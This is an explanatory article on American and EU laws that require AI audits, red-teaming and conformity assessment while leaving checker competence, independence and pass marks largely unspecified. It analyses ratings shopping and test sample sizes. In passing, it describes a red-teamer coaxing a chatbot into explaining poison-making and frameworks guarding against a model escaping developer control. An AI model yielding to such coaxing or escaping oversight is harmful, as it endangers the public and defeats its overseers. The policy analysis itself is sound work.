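# Laws that require AI safety checks without setting standards for the checkers

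## What a required safety check is, and where its quality can be specified

A required safety check is a test, audit or filter that the law requires a company to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to require these checks, often without stating how good they must be or who is qualified to carry them out. Where a law lacks these standards, a company can choose a cheap check over a thorough one, and either may count as compliance.

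In May 2026, an Illinois legislative committee considered a bill that would require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. At a hearing on 13 May, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing in the bill that would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. He was right about the text at the time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed two days earlier, called for an independent audit "consistent with best practices" but set no requirement for the auditor's skill. Amendments on auditors' qualifications followed a week later, and the governor signed the bill in July. This made Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of AI models, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *The Artificial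 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

### Four kinds of check

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot 500 fixed questions about drug doses and count the wrong answers. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. A tester might pose as a novelist and, over twenty messages, coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison it should refuse to discuss.

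An audit examines a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria and ends in a report. If a company claims that its staff read every complaint about self-harm within a day, an auditor might compare the dates in the complaint log and interview the staff. A content classifier is software that sorts text, images or audio into categories such as harmful or allowed. A chatbot company might run one on every reply and block those that score above a set threshold. Each of the four is a check when a rule requires it. The checker is the person or firm that carries it out or, for a classifier, the software's vendor.

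*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people in the field often use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Red-teaming alone can mean different kinds of work. Some red-teaming looks for harms that nobody has foreseen, and for that Bogen recommends a broad group of testers with free rein. Other red-teaming tests whether a known safeguard holds, which may call for specialists and a fixed protocol. A law that requires "red-teaming" without specifying which kind lets the company choose.

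"Audit" is similarly ambiguous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the most advanced AI companies that would confirm the companies' specific claims and measure their systems against standards. Several of its authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, so they know the work and also stand to gain from more of it. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong under that name, objects that such proposals conflate two jobs that require different skills. One is generating facts, for instance by attacking a system to see whether it breaks. The other is analysing evidence that somebody else, often the company, has produced. The public may well assume that an auditor has rerun a company's test when the auditor has only read the company's report of it.

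### Five places to specify quality

A one-sentence rule might read, "A company that offers a chatbot to people under 18 shall have it tested every year for replies that encourage self-harm." Its drafters could add quality requirements in five places.

| Where the law can specify quality | A clause that would do it in the chatbot rule |
|---|---|
| The AI system's required performance | The chatbot may encourage self-harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 test conversations. |
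| The method of the check | Testers hold a set number of long conversations with the version on sale, and some of them try to get round its safeguards. |
| The checker's competence | A tester must first find the faults that the regulator has planted in a set of practice chatbots. |
| The checker's independence | The company may not own the tester, choose it or tie its fee to the result. |
| The inspection of checkers afterwards | The regulator reruns a sample of each tester's work and can bar a tester whose results do not hold up. |

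Without a required level of performance, the company can commission an excellent test, learn that its chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 conversation out of 20, file the report and carry on, having complied with the rule. Bogen advises evaluators to define the acceptable range before they run a test. A threshold set afterwards can drift towards whatever the system scored.

The gap is just as wide for a content classifier. Suppose a chatbot generates a million replies a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a strict threshold, the classifier might catch 900 of the harmful replies but also block 10,000 harmless ones. With a loose threshold, it might catch only 300 and block almost no harmless ones. Wrongly blocked replies annoy customers, so the company has a commercial reason to prefer the loose threshold, and a rule that requires only "a classifier" permits it.

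A pass mark means little unless someone also sets the number and kind of conversations the tester must hold. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that a tester sees no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. A tester therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A tester who stops at 300 can show only that the rate is below 1 in 100. A chatbot that fails in 1 conversation out of 200, fifty times the 1-in-10,000 limit, would get through 300 conversations without a failure about 22% of the time.

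The choice of conversations matters as much as their number. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to meet two conditions that three hundred polite questions from a calm adult would not satisfy: confirming that they are testing the version the public uses, and testing safeguards under strong attack as well as in ordinary use.

There is a good argument against writing all this into a statute. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can become box-ticking, and that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. They would fix the goals, leave the practices adaptable and let auditors choose their own metrics. Laws usually compromise by pointing to outside standards, which works only if those standards exist. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testimony for the trade association NetChoice, Bos (2026) objected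 that the amended Illinois bill relied on "generally accepted auditing standards" that nobody had yet written for advanced AI. NetChoice wanted the audit requirement removed, but Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, also find no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria.

The more a law leaves to the checker's judgement, the more it depends on the checker's competence. Curran's neighbour could perhaps work through a script of prepared conversations, but would do much worse at inventing new ways to get past a safeguard, or at noticing that the test version differed from the one on sale. A law can require credentials and experience, which are easy to specify and verify. It can also require a proficiency test, in which the checker works on cases whose right answers the examiner already knows. Credentials are weaker evidence than a test result, because a tester with years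 of experience can still miss a planted fault. Competence also covers several fields. Brundage and colleagues list AI evaluation, safety, security and governance as the minimum, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons, and they expect lead auditors to subcontract.

A competent tester may still have reasons to be lenient, and a company may also be able to choose among testers' reports. If the company can commission five testers, each of whom holds 300 conversations, and file only the most favourable report, the faulty chatbot that had a 22% chance of a clean result with one tester has about a 72% chance of getting at least one. This is called ratings shopping, and it can happen even if all five testers are honest. Banning fees that depend on the result would not stop it. Brundage and colleagues add that such a ban is insufficient in any case, since an auditor may believe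 that next year's contract depends on this year's findings. Bogen looks more broadly at who controls which systems the checker may examine, what questions the checker may ask and whether the findings are made public.

Finally, without inspection, the only evidence that a checker met its requirements is the checker's own word. A tester who held 3,000 conversations could report 30,000 with little risk of being caught. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. They suggest, among other methods, having a second auditor with the same access repeat the work.

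A law can leave one of the five places blank without being weak, because strength in another can partly make up for it. If the regulator kept its own secret set of test conversations and ran them on every chatbot, it would matter much less who paid the private tester. A loose rule on method may do little harm if inspectors are strict and checkers are good. The one-sentence chatbot rule specifies nothing in any of the five places, so the company can hire its neighbour to do the check.

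### Certification, accreditation and conformity assessment

AI laws borrow some of their vocabulary for safety checks from older product safety laws. The broadest term is conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, conformity assessment includes testing, inspection, certification and accreditation, and a first, second or third party may do the work. The first party is the maker, the second is typically a customer, and the third is independent of both. A law can therefore require a conformity assessment without requiring anyone other than the maker to examine the product.

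Certification requires a third party, which declares in writing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17065, sets rules for the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify products, according to a summary by ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry.

Accreditation concerns the checker. The *Glossary* on StandardsPortal.org defines it as a third party's attestation that a body is competent to carry out specific assessment tasks. The National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995) placed it a level above the maker's own tests, independent laboratory tests and product certification.

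In the chatbot example, the company could test its own product and declare that it complies, which would be a conformity assessment. A testing firm could certify the chatbot, and a national body could accredit the testing firm. Accreditation would deal with the problem of Curran's neighbour, but it would not set a pass mark. An accredited firm can issue a valid certificate against a requirement that almost any chatbot would meet.

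### The race-to-the-cheapest hypothesis

Suppose a law requires a check and leaves its quality open. The race-to-the-cheapest hypothesis is that companies will then buy the cheapest check that satisfies the law, and that checkers will compete to supply it. It has four premises:

1. The checked company chooses the checker and pays for the check.
2. Outsiders cannot see how good the check was.
3. A lenient check satisfies the law as well as a strict one.
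4. The company bears little of the harm from a defect that the check misses.

The premises depend on one another. A company that bore the full cost of its chatbot's failures would want a strict check whatever the law required. If customers could tell good checks from bad ones, a strict checker could charge more. "Cheapest" can also mean either a low fee or a favourable result, and a checker may offer one without the other. An inexperienced tester may charge little but raise many false alarms, and a company might pay extra for a famous firm that asks few questions.

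The existing market for AI assessment fits the hypothesis fairly well on choice and payment. Brundage and colleagues report that developers take part voluntarily, negotiate the terms of each contract and can influence what the checker publishes. A checker who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The premise would no longer hold if a law had a regulator or an insurer assign the checker and pay the fee. Where companies do choose, it would suggest that the choice does little damage if harsh checkers kept their clients as often as lenient ones.

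Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. The public and the regulator may be in that position with AI checks even when the company is not. Buck gives two reasons. A report's conclusion may rest on the company's secrets, or on the assessor's own, such as test questions that would lose their value if developers could train on them. Some assessments rest on neither kind of secret, and Buck's examples include the US government's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If outsiders could repeat published tests and get the same results, or if their rankings of checkers predicted which systems later failed, that would be more general evidence that they can judge the quality of checks.

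Whether a lenient check satisfies the law depends on enforcement as well as on the text. A statute with a vague standard may still constrain companies if the regulator rejects weak reports. Evidence of such enforcement would be a record of rejected checks, or of penalties for companies that relied on them. An empty record could mean that every check was adequate or that nobody examined them.

The premise about harm is the least certain of the four. OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators while such testing was still voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues attribute developers' safety testing to competitive, reputational and legal pressure. This is some evidence that missed defects harm these companies, but weaker evidence that the companies want strict checks, because a lenient evaluation can also protect a reputation, at least until something goes wrong. Companies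 paying for tests well beyond the legal minimum, even when they could not advertise the results, would be better evidence against the premise. So would insurers charging less to companies with stricter checkers, since insurers lose their own money when a check misses a defect.

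## What American laws and agreements ask of AI auditors

In 2026, American lawmakers and the White House produced laws, bills and an accord on outside AI audits. These differ most in whether they require companies to hire an auditor. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire one. California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to use one. A draft bill in Congress and a bill in New York would require audits and have a public body approve the auditors. An accord between the White House and AI companies calls for outside assessment but is not backed by a statute. None of the laws or bills sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum failure rate, that an AI system must meet.

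### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the audit duty begins a year later. The duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. Companies below the revenue threshold need no audit under the law, even if their models are equally powerful.

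Each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the company has followed its framework and met the law's other publication duties. The company sets its own thresholds for treating a model as dangerous. Suppose a company promises in its framework to spend two days testing each model for knowledge of biological weapons before release. The auditor would check that the tests took place, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether two days were enough.

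The clause on competence partly addresses John Curran's complaint that his next-door neighbour could be the auditor, because it requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. But the law requires no examination, degree or minimum number of years, and it doesn't specify who judges the auditor's competence, so in practice the company that hires the auditor decides first. Curran seems to have been satisfied, since he signed on as a co-sponsor on 27 May, the day the House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

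The law bars fees that depend on the audit's result and audits in which either party has a financial interest in the other. It does not stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design, or an auditor from taking a job with the company right after the audit. The report must list conflicts of interest among the audit staff, which gives readers some chance to notice them. It must also describe the auditor's method, explain any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor must sign it.

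The company then has 30 days to publish the report and a summary, and to send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may first redact trade secrets and security information, and the state receives the redacted copy. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before 2028, to find and fix problems early. A trial would also let a company learn how strict an auditor is before choosing one for the published report.

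Only the attorney general can sue to fine a company that fails to have the required audit. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue, and up to $3 million for each later one. The fines apply to developers. The law creates no licence or registry for auditors, and no body to inspect their work or bar bad auditors. The emergency management agency must publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements with it, but it need not list auditors. An auditor who signs a careless report might still be sued under other laws, which the act leaves in force.

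The attorney general can challenge weak audits indirectly. A company is liable if it fails to have an audit "as required", so the attorney general could argue in court that a report from an incompetent auditor does not count. Until a judge rules on that argument, companies will not know how much the competence clause requires.

### What "generally accepted auditing standards" can mean for AI

Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". NetChoice objected that nobody had written these for advanced AI. In accounting, though, the phrase has a settled meaning. It refers to the rules that American auditors follow when they examine a company's accounts, which cover training, independence, planning and gathering evidence. Those rules depend on a second set of rules, on how to keep accounts, which the auditor uses to check what the company has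 reported.

The accountants' rules would suit some claims about AI much better than others. If a company claims that it tested every model before release, an auditor can sample releases, compare the test records with the release dates and interview the staff. If the company claims that its tests would have caught a dangerous ability, the auditor must also judge how hard the testers should have tried, with which tools and over how many attempts. Accounting standards do not help with that, and AI researchers have not agreed on an answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a guide to the American proposals, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends.

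Most of what Illinois requires of its auditors falls under the first claim. The phrase therefore means more than NetChoice suggested, but only because the audit is narrow. An auditor can follow accounting practice, find that the company kept its promises and still know little about whether the model is safe.

The words "best practices" might bring in methods from AI testing. But few firms do this work, so in the early years "best practices" would largely mean their own habits. Bramwell (2026) goes further in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complaining that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

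### How California's certification bill became a voluntary scheme

California's Senate Bill 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private organisations to certify AI models for safety. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated these organisations. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

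That presumption would have given developers a reason to seek certificates without a mandate. It would also have given a lenient certificate the same legal value as a strict one, while shifting some of the cost of a missed defect from the developer to the victim. The main safeguard was that the attorney general had to approve each organisation's plan for reducing risk. California never tested whether that would have been enough. The bill stalled in committee in May 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and when it came back in January 2026 it no longer included the certificates or the presumption.

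By the summer, the bill had become a plan for a public standard-setter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission that included the attorney general, the head of the state accountancy board, and people from AI businesses, academia and civil society. The commission would have published two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would have set out how auditors should decide whether an AI system met California law, and an "advanced safety standard" would have set criteria for systems that did substantially better than the law required. The state would have designated the most capable auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) to apply the advanced standards. The scheme would have been voluntary, but it would have given auditors public standards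 to work from.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed this version unless the legislature changed it. It argued that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The committee's staff suggested adding working groups and putting the standards through the state's normal rule-making process. Instead, the legislature removed the commission in August and kept the working groups.

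On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to draw up criteria for IVOs. An applicant must show expertise, explain how it manages conflicts of interest and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its findings or fails to follow appropriate standards.

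The main loss was the two sets of state standards. The agency must consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, but it doesn't have to write any for AI systems, and the IVOs it approves may use different methods. A small part of the original legal reward remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one, which the presumption would have made harder.

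### California's registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A red-team exercise that only looks for new ways to break a model may therefore fall outside the definition, as would an audit done only to satisfy Illinois law.

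Registration is closer to a business listing than to a licence, because the auditor does not have to pass a test. The auditor supplies a name, contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures, including the basis for any claim that they are accurate or reliable. Someone with no auditing skills could probably register, but would break the law by conducting an audit without a team that had the necessary skills.

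The conduct rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the matter under review. Staff may not seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not. The agency may still add its own professional standards.

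Auditors' methods must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so the clause requires nothing if there are none. California is more definite for licensed accountants, who satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's ethics code and its standards for examining claims outside ordinary financial accounts. Those standards could plausibly serve as a template for the Illinois audit too, although they also don't specify how to judge whether an AI model's safety tests were good enough.

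The agency can investigate a complaint, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. It has no duty to inspect auditors who have received no complaints. The scheme may also be expensive for its size. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered the lower figure and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small team of specialist testers.

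Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a company to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two laws as "new audit requirements". SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, and AB 1405 puts duties only on auditors. In the April 2025 text of AB 1405, reproduced by LegiPlex, the registry covered only audits required by another state law, and California had no such law for AI. The final definition also includes audits that companies commission voluntarily, so the registry will have audits to cover.

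### The federal draft and the New York bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would both require audits and regulate the auditors. Twice a year, each large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

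The federal auditors would have a harder job than those in Illinois because they would judge whether a company's framework was adequate, as well as whether the company had followed it. The draft defines an adequate framework as one that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could apply that test and reach opposite conclusions, and a company that could choose between them would prefer the one who approved its model. Suppose both expect a model to save 1,000 lives through better medicine, and both think the worst accident would kill a million people. An auditor who puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 10,000 expects 100 deaths and approves the model. An auditor who puts it at 1 in 100 expects 10,000 deaths and rejects it.

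The draft has several defences against that kind of shopping. The center's director would set minimum requirements for audits, and could license an applicant only after finding every part of its proposed method adequate. IVOs would send their reports straight to the director, and the reports would describe any limits on their access. The director could order another audit to reproduce or validate the findings of an earlier one. The director would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, so an auditor could lose its whole business by being too lenient with one client.

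Other clauses, however, would make auditors less accountable. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had audited, unless a plaintiff proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might attract auditors who would otherwise refuse the work for fear of ruinous claims, but it would leave loss of the licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness. The audit section would also lapse three years after enactment, with the first audits due at the end of the first year. That allows four or five audits of each developer, which leaves little time to discover which auditors had given unsound approvals.

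If Congress passed a similar law, it could replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois law lets companies comply by following a federal law instead, if the state has designated that law as substantially equivalent and it requires outside audits that are at least as demanding.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require a yearly outside report on whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Until 2029, the developer could hire anyone without a financial stake in it, and the bill sets no test of skill. From 2029, a state office would have to accredit the verifiers, who would need expertise in both corporate compliance and AI model safety.

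Two details of the New York bill address weaknesses in the Illinois law. The verifier would check whether the company's redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the findings. The verifier, rather than the company, would also publish the summary. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to use IVOs, according to DLA Piper.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Federal draft | New York S. 10373 |
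|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to hire an auditor | Yearly, from 2028 | None | Twice a year | Yearly |
| The AI system's required performance | Whatever the company's framework promises | None | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| The method of the check | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Recognised industry standards, where they exist; IVOs propose their own methods | Federal minimum requirements; IVOs propose their own methods | State rules on access and report contents, due by July 2028 |
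| The checker's competence | "Demonstrated competence" and experience of hiring experts | Necessary skills on each audit team; IVOs must satisfy a state agency | Federal licence | No requirement until 2029, then state accreditation |
| The checker's independence | No financial interest; no fee tied to the result | No review of own work; limits on job moves; for IVOs, no fee tied to the result | Independence from the AI industry; disclosure of funding | No financial stake; no fee tied to the result |
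| The inspection of checkers afterwards | None | Investigation of complaints; removal from the registry or suspension as an IVO | Repeat audits on the director's order; loss of licence | Loss of accreditation, from 2029 |

Drafters evidently found it easier to write rules about auditors than about AI systems. The row on independence contains many specific prohibitions, while the row on performance mostly refers to the company's own promises. In every column, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The federal draft and, starting in 2029, New York's bill would limit which auditors it can choose, but this would protect against lenient auditors only to the extent that the licensing body was strict.

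### The White House accord and its critic

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. According to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

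Avani Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on them. Customers might mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work.

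Desai discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Rules that favoured accredited assessors would bring her firm business and shut out some of its rivals. Her interest is a reason to be cautious about the remedy, especially about how much accreditation would improve the assessments. It matters less for her description of the gap, since anyone can check the accord for the missing definitions. The loophole she describes is wider than the one in Illinois, where a company must at least find an auditor with some record of employing experts.

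### Why California dropped its earlier audit clauses

California legislators tried several times to require AI audits before they turned to regulating auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the attempts. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. An early version of SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, would have required regular outside audits with a public summary. Both passed without those clauses. A bill on AI in health care also lost its audit clause, as did a bill on chatbots for children, which Governor Newsom later vetoed.

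The Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405 in a letter. They argued that being a third party mattered less than being a certified professional, bound by standards and answerable for misconduct, and they called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The committee's staff inferred from the letter that the main obstacle to mandatory audits may have been the lack of rules on who can audit and by what standards, rather than a lack of interest in audits.

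One letter from opponents is weak evidence of why legislators removed clauses from other bills. The associations' objections are also hard to satisfy. They opposed a bill that would create a registry and conduct rules for auditors, partly because auditors lacked such rules. When SB 813 proposed a commission to write standards, the Chamber replied that proper standards bodies convene thousands of experts over many years. A company that wanted to avoid audits could make both arguments indefinitely.

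There is still a sound argument for setting standards first. A mandate creates immediate demand, and if nobody can tell a good audit from a bad one, the firms most willing to sign off may win the early contracts and shape what later clients expect. The opposing argument is that standards should be based on practical experience. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in 2024 that building a prototype AI testing regime was the way to learn what such a regime should require. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests by qualified third parties, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the Illinois bill. The trade associations therefore do not speak for every company that would face an audit.

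A law can also require audits and set standards for the auditors at the same time. Two California bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, which were before the legislature in July 2026, would require yearly audits and have the attorney general write the auditors' professional standards. Illinois has put the audit requirement first. Its developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, which is the deadline for California's criteria for IVOs and a year before California's registry opens. Apart from narrower mandates such as New York City's law on hiring tools, the first Illinois audits will be the earliest American evidence of what companies buy when the law requires an audit but leaves most of the audit's quality unspecified.

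## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI partly as it regulates lifts, toys and medical devices. Under its AI Act of 2024, a company that makes a "high-risk" AI system must assess it against the law's requirements, sign a declaration that it complies and attach the CE mark, which shows compliance with EU product rules. The AI Act sets requirements for the system itself, whereas the Illinois law starts from a company's own published promises. The Act also regulates outside checkers in much more detail than the Illinois law does. But makers may assess many high-risk systems themselves, and the technical standards supporting the requirements were still overdue in 2026.

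### The requirements and who checks them

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. Or it may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under existing EU safety law, as is the case for many medical devices.

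In both cases the maker, which the Act calls the provider, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, instruct users and allow for human oversight. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, which guards against the drifting thresholds Bogen warned of. But the maker chooses the thresholds, which only have to suit the system's purpose.

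The European Commission's online copy of *Article 43* and the EU's July 2026 amendments set out the rules on who does the assessment. An outside assessor is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as tools for hiring, marking exams or scoring credit | The maker |
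| Biometric systems whose maker has fully applied harmonised standards (or the Commission's substitute, "common specifications") | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body that the maker chooses |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, when they need an outside assessment | A public market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
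| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |
| AI in cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Nobody under this procedure; the products' own laws are to take over the AI requirements |

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

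Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law governing that product requires an outside assessment. Legislators mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind. Most custom-made medical devices, for instance, need no outside assessment even when a mistake could kill the patient, so the high-risk rules don't apply to AI inside them. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which would gain work from more outside assessment, but anyone can check this point against the legal texts.

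### A hiring tool assessed by its maker

A company that sells software that reads job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter cannot use the Act's exemption for systems that play only a minor part in a decision, because the software profiles people. The company must follow the "internal control" procedure in *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The company first checks that its quality management system, its written procedures for design, testing, data handling and other work, satisfies the Act. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that how it built the software and how it plans to monitor it after sale match the documentation.

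The documentation must contain dated and signed test reports, so the company cannot skip testing, but it has a great deal of freedom over what to test. If the software shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, a company that compares shortlisting rates will find that women are 25% less likely to get through. A company that instead measures how often the software agrees with human recruiters might find 90% agreement for both sexes and see no problem. The Act requires makers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

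If the company is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the software's compliance. It attaches the CE mark, in digital form if necessary, and registers the software in an EU database. It must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years. No outsider has to read the documentation before the software goes on sale.

Regulators can demand the documentation and data later, and a company that broke the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Self-assessment involves no outside auditors who might be lenient, so its reliability depends almost entirely on how often and how closely regulators check.

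### A face-recognition system and the missing standards

Suppose a company makes cameras that compare the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned fans, in a country that allows this. If harmonised standards covered all the Act's requirements and the company had applied them in full, it could choose to assess its own system. If the standards don't exist and the Commission has not issued common specifications, the company must have a notified body assess it.

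Until standards are available, biometric systems must undergo an outside check, which is more independent than a company's own assessment but relies on vaguer criteria. Once the standards are available, a company that follows all of them can skip the outside check.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what the notified body does:

1. The company applies to one notified body, submits its documentation and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another.
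2. The notified body examines the quality management system and gives a reasoned decision on it.
3. It examines the system's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data the company used for training and testing.
4. It can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. It can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verification.
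6. It issues a certificate or refuses one, with reasons. If the training data were at fault, the company must retrain the system before applying again.
7. It audits the company periodically and reviews any change that could affect compliance.

Once a company has a certificate for its biometric system, it signs the same kind of declaration as the hiring company and puts the notified body's identification number next to the CE mark. The certificate lasts up to four years.

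The written declaration in the first step limits ratings shopping by preventing a company from commissioning five assessments at once and filing the most favorable one. The company can still apply elsewhere after a refusal, but Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell each other about the certificates they refuse, so the next body should know. Nothing in the procedure prevents a company from asking around beforehand and applying to the body with a reputation for being the most lenient.

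The procedure is less definite about what counts as passing. The Act does not specify which false-match rate is "appropriate" or how many faces the notified body must test. If the cameras wrongly match 1 innocent visitor in 1,000, a crowd of 40,000 will produce about 40 false alarms per game. At 1 in 100,000, it would produce about two every five games. By the arithmetic given earlier for chatbots, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 innocent faces without a false match, but a tester who stopped at 3,000 could also plausibly call the test adequate.

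### What the law demands of notified bodies

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets strict independence requirements. A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessment staff may take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, apart from systems the body needs for its own operations. The body also may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement, whereas the Illinois law has no such ban.

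The article requires "the highest degree of professional integrity" and the "requisite competence in the specific field". The body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI and data. If it subcontracts, it must have enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work. It must also carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. The article sets no minimum amount of coverage.

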